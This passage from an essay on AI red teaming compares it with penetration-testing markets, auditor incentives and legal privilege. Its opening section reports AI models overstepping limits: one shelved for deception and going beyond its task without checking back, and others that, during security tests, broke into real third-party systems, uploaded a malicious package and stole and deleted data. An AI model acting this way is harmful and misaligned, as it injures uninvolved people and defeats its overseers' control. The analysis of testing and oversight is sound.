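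On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

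None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had led a company to withhold a model, so this decision is an important counterexample. It may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI because the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers already had a recent model, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the successor in November. It is harder to predict what a company would do if the model that failed were its only product.

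The finding is unlikely to lead customers to sue over GPT-6.1 Astra, since none of them received the model. But if a related model harmed someone by exceeding its instructions, whoever sued would want to know when OpenAI first saw that behavior and whether it had checked for it in the models already on sale.

### Tests that broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic reported three cases on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake in the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, left the connection open.

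Anthropic added a fourth case in its September assessment of the incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third-party systems, after it was unable to abort its task.

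The tests were designed to measure hacking skill, but they also revealed that the models would attack strangers. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored carrying on. Its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misbehavior. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted limits.

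Anthropic then built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that behavior in a simulation may not match behavior in the real world. At rates like these, a few trials of the exercise would have revealed the problem. The earlier tests missed it because they didn't include this kind of exercise, and running them thousands more times might not have helped.

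Anthropic found the fourth case partly because it was preparing for outside scrutiny. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. One incident can't settle how much outside scrutiny adds.

Unlike the target of a penetration test, the victims had not agreed to take part. None of the four prompts told the model which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking for an internet connection would probably have cost very little compared with the possible damage from a break-in. A victim could therefore use Learned Hand's formula to argue that Anthropic or its partner was negligent. Extensive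 testing would be a weak defense because the testing itself caused the harm.

Other testers had similar problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

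Anthropic's tests and the British one used models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is often necessary to learn what a model can do. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before running its unreleased models this way. The precaution is reasonable after four break-ins, but small research groups may struggle to meet the conditions, leaving fewer outsiders able to look for the worst failures.

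## What the market for penetration testing shows

Companies have paid outsiders to break into their computers for much longer than they have paid them to attack chatbots. Like buyers of AI red teaming, buyers of penetration tests want both proof that they took care and a real search for weaknesses. Researchers have had time to study what happens when the buyer cares more about the proof.

### How a company buys a test

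Usually somebody outside the company asks for a penetration test. A shop that takes card payments has to satisfy the card industry, a software supplier its large customers, and a bank its regulator. An insurer may also ask about testing before selling a policy against cyberattacks. The company lists the systems it wants attacked, and testing firms quote a price based largely on how many days their staff will spend.

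Suppose a small company that sells payroll software needs a report to show a customer. One firm offers ten days of work by two experienced testers for $40,000. Another offers four days by a junior tester for $8,000. A third offers to run an automated scanner overnight and tidy up the output for $3,000. All three will deliver a document called a penetration test report, with a summary for managers, a list of weaknesses ranked by severity, and advice on fixing them. If the company only needs the document, the third offer is the best value. If it wants to know how a thief would get in, it needs the first. But it may not have anyone who can tell the three apart.

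These offers are invented, but testing firms have complained about rivals who sell vulnerability assessments "badged as penetration tests", according to Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards report highlight*. A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without necessarily trying to exploit them. Competitors have an interest in making this complaint, but it fits the wider findings of *The simulated security assessment ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), which drew on interviews with 54 people from testing firms, their clients and the industry's coordinating bodies. Knowles and colleagues found that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services. They traced these problems to the beginning and end of a job, and thought that standards might be needed there rather than for the methods of attack.

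Written methods may have little influence on testers. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) describes an earlier comparison by van den Hout, who found that only one of the methodologies he reviewed was widely used. He also found that testers did not follow its advice on how to structure their work.

Many buyers don't look closely at what they get. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small Danish software firms that sell to other businesses, one interviewee said customers were "basically satisfied" once they had an audit report from PwC, and "it could have been KPMG or anyone else". Another interviewee would give a customer the latest penetration test report instead of running a new test, though customers could run their own if they gave notice. Large customers also sent questionnaires, which the study describes as generic and aimed more at compliance than at security.

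### What the card industry requires

The best-known rule that makes companies buy penetration tests is a private standard, the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS). The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies set up in 2006, writes it for everyone who handles card data. The standard is not law, but a shop that wants to take cards needs an account with a bank that processes the payments, and the bank requires the shop to comply. The current version is 4.0.1 (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024), and the council was still issuing guidance on it in July 2026 (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*).

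Requirement 11.4 of PCI DSS deals with penetration tests. It settles some questions of scope and leaves others to the company.

| Question | What PCI DSS requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| What to attack | The whole boundary of the systems that handle card data, plus critical systems, from inside and outside the network | Where that boundary runs, since the company may wall off the rest of its network |
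| How often | At least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change | Whether to test more often |
| Who tests | Someone qualified and organizationally independent, who may be an employee | Which tester to hire, and at what price |
| How hard to try | A written method, based on approaches the industry accepts, that covers both applications and the network | The type, depth and complexity of the testing |
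| What to repair | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, followed by a repeat test | How urgent each repair is, under the company's own risk ranking |

Isolating the card systems from the rest of the network improves security and makes the test smaller and cheaper. The company has to test that isolation every year, or every six months if it provides services to other companies that handle card data. But a thief who wants something other than card numbers may find it in the part of the network that the standard doesn't cover.

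The guidance printed beside the requirement says that a penetration test has no "pass" or "fail", and that the best outcome is a list of weaknesses the company didn't know about. It describes a test that finds nothing as "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". It also rules out scanning for known weaknesses as a substitute, because a skilled tester combines several small weaknesses to get further into the system.

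Assessors check compliance by examining the test's method, scope and results, and by interviewing staff. The documents can show that a qualified person attacked the right systems within the past year, but they are weaker evidence of how hard that person tried. The requirement does not prohibit a report with no findings.

The payment processor that enforces PCI DSS on a shop also wants to keep the shop's business. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, point to this conflict and recommend an independent supervisor. They cite industry reports of penalties between $5,000 and $100,000 a month. According to Verizon figures they also cite, full compliance fell from 43.4 percent of organizations in 2020 to 32.4 percent in 2022 and 14.3 percent in 2023. They regard the last drop as temporary, because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard.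 Verizon sells security assessments, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

Park and Hastings also argue that tougher enforcement goes with better compliance, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. They had no compliance rate for US health privacy law, so they multiplied the share of organizations penalized by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one, which gave about 92 percent. The same formula would give 100 percent compliance if the regulator never penalized anyone.

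### How much a certificate tells a buyer

Most online shops are too small to need a visit from an assessor. They fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pay for a remote automated scan every quarter. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict these scans are by building a fake shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the card industry's council. After each scan they fixed only what the service required, and repeated this until the shop received a certificate.

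| Scanning service | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which shared one scanning system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None of them found that an attacker could send commands to the shop's database through the login form, one of the oldest attacks on websites. Some services detected a database that anyone on the internet could reach, which should have meant automatic failure, but certified the shop anyway.

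Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service left more flaws in place than one that cost a twelfth as much, and it gave the same results as one that cost a sixth as much. A shop owner couldn't have learned this from the certificates. The researchers knew only because they had planted the flaws. They had to keep the services' names secret because some contracts banned customers from publishing test results.

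Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shopping websites with their own, less intrusive scanner and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. This shows that websites can pass automated scans, the cheapest part of a required security program, despite such violations. A shop pays for the scan because it needs the certificate, and a stricter service would require more repairs first. The experiment is several years old, and because it covers automated scans, it doesn't show how well human penetration testers do.

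### Target's certificate and the suit against Trustwave

In late 2013 thieves stole 40 million credit and debit card numbers from the American retailer Target. Two months before the breach, the security firm Trustwave had told Target that it complied with the card industry's standards, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*.

A breach so soon after certification could have several explanations. Trustwave would be at fault if its assessor was careless, but not if the standard didn't cover the weakness or if Target changed something after the assessment.

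Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave in a Chicago federal court on March 24, 2014. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reports that they wanted at least $5 million for the cost of cancelling and reissuing cards. Target already faced about 100 lawsuits over the breach, but this one also tried to hold a provider of card-security services liable, which Digital Transactions called a "rare step".

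The banks alleged that Trustwave had also been monitoring Target's network for intruders, which would have made it responsible for missing the thieves during the breach. Trustwave denied it. Hemenway (2014), in *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target*, reported that its chief executive, Robert McCullen, said Target "did not outsource its data security or IT obligations to Trustwave". Both banks dropped the case about a week after filing it. Larose (2014), in *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave*, a note on her law firm's website, attributed the withdrawal to a mistaken allegation against Trustwave. The banks gave no reason in their filings.

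Trustwave denied the claim about monitoring, but no judge considered whether its assessment had been careless, so the case settled nothing about assessors. The banks withdrew the suit but kept the right to sue again, so the withdrawal wasn't a finding in Trustwave's favor either. A later ruling in the Target litigation concerned privilege, or what the company's lawyers could keep confidential, and not the quality of the assessment.

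A bank that brought such a claim again would face obstacles. It had no contract with the assessor, and American courts are often reluctant to let plaintiffs without a contract recover purely financial losses in negligence. It would also have to prove that the assessor's negligence caused its losses, and Target might not have repaired the weakness before the thieves arrived even if the assessor had reported it.

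The family in the hypothetical chatbot case might do better against an outside red team on one of these points, because a death isn't a purely financial loss. They would still have to show that the testers owed a duty to the chatbot's users and not only to the company that hired them. If courts found no such duty, the testers would face little legal risk from the users their work was meant to protect, but they could still lose the client to a more agreeable firm the next year.

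### Whether required security works less well

Security professionals often complain that companies do just enough to satisfy a rule. The most useful data come from American healthcare, where the law requires organizations to disclose breaches. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares security products that organizations bought before they had suffered a breach (proactive investments) with products they bought afterwards (reactive investments). *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) describes the sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years.

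Kwon and Johnson used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate at which failures occur over time. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means fewer failures. An appendix to the study gives the results with security spending converted to estimated dollars:

| Factor | Ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of proactive spending | 0.960 | 4 percent fewer failures |
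| One more unit of reactive spending | 0.998 | No detectable difference |
| Extra effect of a legal requirement on each unit of proactive spending | 1.032 | Most of the 4 percent disappears |
| The legal requirement itself, with no security spending | 0.212 | About a fifth as many failures |

Without a legal requirement, each unit of proactive spending was associated with 4 percent fewer failures. With a requirement, the failure ratio was 0.960 × 1.032 ≈ 0.991, a reduction of less than 1 percent. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investment does more good than investment under pressure. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a student summary of the study, suggests this is because an organization under a mandate may try to meet it instead of analyzing its own threats.

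That may be right, but the last row of the table shows that hospitals under a legal requirement had far fewer failures to begin with. Perhaps the law had already made them take the most useful measures, leaving fewer failures for extra spending to prevent. The table does not show that security laws backfire, though the third row might suggest it when read alone.

The study measured products such as firewalls, antivirus software and encryption, but not penetration tests, and its data are from 2005 to 2009. Nobody assigned hospitals to spend early or late, so well-run hospitals may have bought early but avoided breaches for other reasons.

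Newer hospital studies give less clear results. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security practices in substance from those that adopt them symbolically, and argue that this affects how much they gain from security spending. Li, Yoo and Kettinger, in *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments in Reducing Organizational Security*, found that security investment reduced breaches in less digitalized hospitals and increased them in highly digitalized ones. It seems unlikely that the investment itself caused more breaches. Hospitals with better monitoring may notice more of them, or the hospitals under heaviest attack may buy the most protection. Either would make breach counts an unreliable measure of whether security spending works.

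Security vendors publish more direct but weak evidence, including surveys of why customers buy tests and how many of the problems found they fix. The vendor chooses the questions, usually surveys its own customers or volunteers, and profits if readers decide to buy more. For example, Kroll (2014) used surveys it had sponsored to warn that healthcare organizations overemphasized a "checklist" mentality, while selling services to those organizations. The warning may well be true, and it agrees with the interviews from Denmark and Britain. But none of this work compares companies that bought penetration tests to satisfy a rule with similar companies that bought them to find weaknesses.

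### Paying the auditors differently in Gujarat

The best experiment on who should pay a tester was done on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its license.

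A factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. In the trial, factories that kept the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking all the readings properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

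- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and earn a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' readings earned more than those whose readings did not.

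Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures sat just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, false passes were 80 percent less likely. Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same season and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

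The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power unless emissions were far above the limit, so only the dirtiest factories had much to fear from an honest report.

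The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecking does little good if factories can still hire the most lenient auditor, and a higher fee without rechecking only pays auditors more. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300, and they caution that the results might fade over time or fail to apply in other industries.

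### Regulators who read the report, and bounties for flaws

Financial regulators have not changed how testers are paid, but they have changed how tests are run and overseen. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, a threat-intelligence firm studies who would want to attack a particular bank and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems without most of its security staff knowing about the exercise. The regulator helps set the scope, sees the results and follows up on the repairs.

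In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, compared with ten days in the expensive offer to the payroll company. Some firms may use their own testers but must bring in outsiders for at least every third test.

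The bank still pays and usually chooses the testers from those who meet the official criteria, so a tester may still hope for repeat business. But the bank can no longer decide alone to test an easy target or keep a bad result from its regulator. These tests are too expensive for most companies and require specialists who are in short supply. No trial seems to have compared their results with those of ordinary penetration tests, so the argument for them is based on their design.

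In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they find, with larger rewards for more serious flaws. This gives testers a different reason to try hard, because they earn nothing if they find nothing. But they look where they can earn money fastest, and they don't usually record what they tried without success. A month with few reports could mean that the product is secure or that the rewards are too small.

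The company also decides which flaws count and often requires hunters to keep them confidential. Delaying disclosure gives it time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. Critics object when the confidentiality terms have no end date, or cover flaws the company has rejected or never fixed, because then the company is paying for silence.

Uber is an extreme example. In 2016 two hackers stole data on about 57 million riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which made the extortion payment look like an ordinary bounty, and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The public learned of the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony.

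### What carries over to AI

An AI company that chooses and pays its own outside red team has the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat factories. The conflict is probably milder, because an AI company often wants to know what is wrong with its product, whereas a factory gained nothing from an accurate reading of its own smoke.

A central fund with fixed fees would be fairly easy to copy, and the largest developers could afford to pay into one. Random assignment would be harder, because few people can test whether a model would help with biological weapons, and they need weeks to learn how a particular company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where getting to know a client takes auditors a lot of effort. There are also so few frontier developers that a testing firm might lose a large part of its income by annoying one of them, which is an argument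 for not letting developers choose their testers.

Rechecking is in one way easier for AI than for factory emissions, because a second team can repeat recorded attacks on a saved copy of the model, while engineers can't measure the same smoke again. Repeating the attacks would catch a tester who invented results or scored them leniently, but it would miss the more likely problem of an attack that neither team tried.

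Planting known flaws in a copy of the model would be a better check, and the fake shop suggests that an independent body could use this method to compare red teams. The planted flaws would have to resemble accidental ones, and a team that found them all could still miss a kind of failure that nobody had thought to plant. Even so, the results would give buyers some basis for choosing between a $3,000 test and a $40,000 one, and buyers of penetration tests mostly lack such a basis.

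The accuracy bonus depended on having a right answer. The auditors measured a pollutant's concentration and compared it with a legal limit. Card-industry scanners can score many flaws from 0 to 10 for severity, and a shop must repair anything that scores 4 or above. Some AI failures are nearly as clear, such as giving working instructions for making a nerve agent. But experts might disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving man was kind or dangerous. A bonus for accuracy, or a bounty per finding, would draw testers toward the clear cases and away from those that experts might dispute.

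The comparison with penetration testing is weakest when it comes to repairs. If a tester gets into a database because it has no password, the company sets one, and the same attack fails when the tester repeats it. The tester who talked to the invented chatbot all night saw it fail in three conversations out of ten. Suppose retraining cuts that rate to one in ten. If she repeats her ten conversations, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them will go well (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the company will record the fault as repaired when it is still there. By the 3/*n* rule, she would need about 300 conversations without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 percent. The retraining may also have changed how the chatbot behaves in conversations she never tested, so the single repeat test that PCI DSS requires after a repair would not be enough.

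## How legal privilege shapes what testers write down

In the invented case, the tester who talked to the chatbot all night wrote a report that the family's lawyers could read to a jury. Next time, the company might ask a law firm to run the test, hire the tester and receive her report. If another family sued and asked for the report during pre-trial discovery, the company would answer that it was a confidential communication with its lawyers. Two legal rules determine whether a judge would accept that answer, and companies that try to satisfy them often change who runs a test and how much anyone writes down.

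### What the two rules protect

Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It covers an engineer's email asking the company's lawyer whether a fault breaks consumer law, but not an email asking a colleague how to fix the fault, even if the engineer copies in the lawyer.

A test report can help a lawyer judge whether the company is breaking the law and also help engineers repair the product. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), a study of how companies respond to data breaches, explains that many courts ask which purpose was the main one when deciding whether a document is privileged. Some courts are stricter and refuse protection if the document had any purpose besides legal advice.

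In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit held that a client doesn't lose privilege by explaining a complicated tax matter with an accountant present, as long as the accountant is there to help the lawyer give advice. The same rule can cover a red teamer if the lawyer needs her to explain what a company's chatbot does before he can judge whether it breaks the law. If the company mainly wants her expertise rather than the lawyer's advice, *Kovel* doesn't apply.

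Work-product protection is a separate rule that shields material prepared because a lawsuit is expected. Courts often ask whether the company would have produced much the same document if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. If so, the rule doesn't apply. The other side can sometimes get protected material by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship.

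A company can also lose, or "waive," protection by sharing a document. Showing a privileged report to almost any outsider can waive privilege, and so can passing it to employees who don't need it. Work-product protection usually survives unless the document reaches an opponent. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a report to a regulator can still withhold it from people who sue.

Neither rule protects the facts themselves. The family's lawyer can ask the tester under oath whether the chatbot stops mentioning the crisis line in long conversations. She has to answer even if she learned this during a privileged test, but she can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer. Privilege still helps the company a lot because, without the report, the family's lawyer has to know what to ask. The report would give him the failure rate, the date and the names of everyone who read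 it.

### Four data-breach reports

After a data breach, a company usually hires a security firm to find out how the thieves got in. If customers sue, they want the firm's report. Four rulings show what judges look for when deciding whether the report is privileged.

| Case | How the company arranged the investigation | Did the lawyers' report stay confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | It ran one investigation for the card industry and a separate one for its lawyers | Yes |
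| Capital One (2020) | Its law firm directed a security firm that already worked for the bank, and dozens of technical staff received the report | No |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Its lawyers arranged the work, but IT staff and the FBI received the report | No |
| Rutter's (2021) | The security firm worked alongside the company's IT staff and sent its report straight to the company | No |

Capital One had followed the standard legal advice. In 2019 it discovered that someone had stolen data about 100 million customers, and it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. The bank and the law firm then signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate under Debevoise's direction. But Mandiant had already worked for the bank under a contract for almost identical services, and the bank first paid for the investigation from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The judge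 concluded that Capital One would have commissioned essentially the same report even if nobody had threatened to sue.

In the Rutter's case, the contract suggested that the lawyers didn't yet know whether there had been a breach when they hired the investigators, so the judge doubted that they were preparing for a lawsuit. Clark Hill, itself a law firm, said it had run a separate business investigation, as Target had, but the judge found little evidence of one. He also took the report's security recommendations as a sign that the firm had wanted technical expertise rather than legal advice.

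Other judges have been more generous. In a case over a breach at the hotel company Marriott, the court protected a report containing security recommendations because Marriott's lawyers had hired IBM to help them with a limited legal problem. Schwarcz and colleagues describe the case law as unpredictable even for very sophisticated lawyers. Still, the losing companies made a similar mistake, treating an investigation they needed to run their businesses as privileged because a lawyer was involved.

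### Tests before anything has gone wrong

Red teaming before a launch is harder to protect from disclosure than a breach investigation. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the company usually can't claim it expected a particular lawsuit. Courts also tend to treat routine testing as part of making a product. After the health insurer Premera suffered a breach in 2015, it tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years. The judge called the audits "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and ordered the company to hand them over, although its lawyers had supervised them.

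The restaurant chain Arby's was more successful in protecting communications from before its own breach. Its lawyers had hired a technical consultant solely to help them work out whether the company met the card industry's security standard, and the court treated the consultant's communications with them as privileged.

A large AI developer might have a stronger work-product claim than Premera did. OpenAI already faces a series of lawsuits over suicides, so it can reasonably expect more. But it would have to show that it would not have run much the same test without the prospect of litigation. That would be difficult for a company that has publicly promised to test every model for self-harm, because the promise suggests a business reason for the test.

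### The lawyers' plan for red teaming

*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how a company could try to protect its red-team reports with legal privilege. They wrote it for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, while President Biden's order on AI was still in force. They thought privilege would probably apply if a lawyer directed the test in order to give advice about specific laws, but they offered "no guarantees".

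They recommend splitting the work between two teams, as Target did. One tests the product for ordinary business reasons. The other, preferably from a different supplier, looks for legal risks under the direction of outside lawyers. The contract should state that the testers are helping the lawyers give advice, and the report should connect each finding to a possible legal claim. Only employees who need the results to deal with those legal risks should receive them. In their view, the clearest way to secure privilege is for the outside lawyers to do the testing themselves.

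Eichen and colleagues, who regard red teaming as essential, sensibly want testers to be able to write freely. Good red teaming leaves a long paper trail, including failed attacks and early guesses, and a company that fears seeing it in court may test less or write less. Testers also need a lawyer's help with some questions. An engineer can see that a hiring tool prefers some applicants to others, but may not know whether the difference amounts to illegal discrimination.

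The authors worked at Luminos.Law, a law firm that advises on AI, and lawyers earn fees when companies follow this kind of advice. DLA Piper, a much larger firm, openly sells the testing itself. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes its method. Lawyers list the laws that apply to a product, write prompts intended to make the chatbot break them, and score each answer from 1 for minimal risk to 5 for critical risk. Another AI model then generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. Blair and colleagues compare the lawyer's part to questioning a reluctant witness, asking the same thing in different ways until the witness reveals the answer.

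A year later, DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) reported that the firm had tested a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and other products for very large companies. Its lawyers found that small technical changes could weaken safeguards that engineers believed they hadn't touched. Many clients called the lawyers in just before launch, when repairs were expensive. The document is labeled "Attorney Advertising" and gives no failure rates, so readers can't check how well the method works. Both findings are plausible, though, and would be useful to any company whether or not the reports were privileged.

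DLA Piper bases its argument for using lawyers on their skills, and its 2024 paper cites a further advantage, that a test by an outside firm counts as a third-party evaluation. This advantage is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep privileged tests secret, because an outside evaluation reassures customers only if they can learn something about its results.

The advice also affects what testers look for. Protection is strongest for a test tied to a particular law, such as copyright or employment discrimination, and weakest for an open-ended search. A tester who notices something strange that fits no legal category would have to pass it to the business team, whose reports an opponent in a lawsuit can probably get. The lawyers' test is therefore likely to cover harms that plaintiffs already sue over, while surprising failures end up in the least protected files.

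Eichen and colleagues wrote that no court had directly ruled on privilege for AI red teaming, though a later decision may have changed that. A related ruling came in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California copyright suit. OpenAI asked for every prompt the plaintiffs' lawyers had given ChatGPT before suing, including those that had produced nothing useful. The judge protected the prompts because they revealed the lawyers' thinking, except for those behind the examples in the complaint. But those lawyers were preparing to sue, and a developer testing a product before launch would find it much harder to claim that it was preparing for a lawsuit.

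### Using a secret test to prove due care

A test record helps a company in a negligence case only if the jury can see it, which is a problem if the company has claimed privilege over the record.

Suppose the law firm in the invented case ran two tests before the launch. The chatbot responded properly to 500 single messages about self-harm but failed in three of ten all-night conversations. If the company shows the jury the 500 good answers at trial, the judge may order it to hand over the report on the long conversations too, because the two tests concern the same subject and the first is misleading without the second. Lawyers call this subject-matter waiver, and judges often explain it by saying that a company can't use privilege as both a sword and a shield. If the company keeps both tests secret, it goes to trial without its best evidence of care.

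According to Eichen and colleagues, a court is more likely to find that a company waived privilege if the company disclosed something to gain a tactical advantage, disclosed only what was favorable, or gave details instead of a general conclusion.

The company might avoid this problem by running two separate tests. Its business team could send the single messages while its law firm ran the long conversations. The company could then show the jury the business team's results and claim privilege for the rest. Eichen and colleagues don't suggest dividing tests by how likely they are to go badly, and a judge who suspected this might reject the privilege claim. The family could still question the tester about the facts. But a company could reach the same result without planning to deceive anyone, because its lawyers naturally take charge of the most worrying questions.

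Privilege can also hinder repairs. The engineers who fix the fault need the transcripts of the failed conversations, and the people responsible for other safeguards should read them too. Every extra reader makes the report look more like a business document. If the company later wants credit for the repair, it will have to disclose the fault.

For the same reason, Eichen and colleagues say it is safest to tell regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible, based on the privileged tests. A company following that advice would state in its system card that it had tested for self-harm but leave out how often the model failed. Companies have less choice where a statute requires them to disclose particular results.

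### Investigations that end without a report

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence of what happens when lawyers control an investigation. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators (who work out how a breach happened), insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to.

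The Capital One ruling made many lawyers more cautious. One lawyer estimated that investigators used to write a report in about three quarters of his cases and now did so in fewer than a quarter. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because if an investigator suggested nine improvements and the client made only three, the next plaintiff could point to the other six.

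The investigators described practical problems with giving advice orally. An investigator can't read out a list of 7,000 network addresses to block over the phone, and the employee who heard the advice may leave the company. A head of IT can use a written recommendation to persuade executives to pay for better security, which is much harder with a half-remembered conversation. Some investigators compared the lawyers' summaries to a game of telephone. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good or nobody was likely to sue, so the worst failures were the least documented.

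The lawyers also had reasons to limit what investigators wrote down. Investigators often form theories early and turn out to be wrong. In one breach, the chief executive decided that the thieves had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the attack had begun before that computer was compromised. A written guess like that could mislead a jury. Some lawyers complained that investigators padded their reports with standard recommendations to sell more services, and many thought spoken advice was enough. Others disagreed, and one who asked for written recommendations said that leaving them out would look to a judge like an obvious attempt to hide information.

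Investigators found it hard to object because much of their work came from law firms. One admitted to being "a lot more afraid of the lawyers than the client". Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, they had reason to please whoever could hire them again. Schwarcz and colleagues add that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, so many companies give up a useful document to guard against lawsuits that are never filed.

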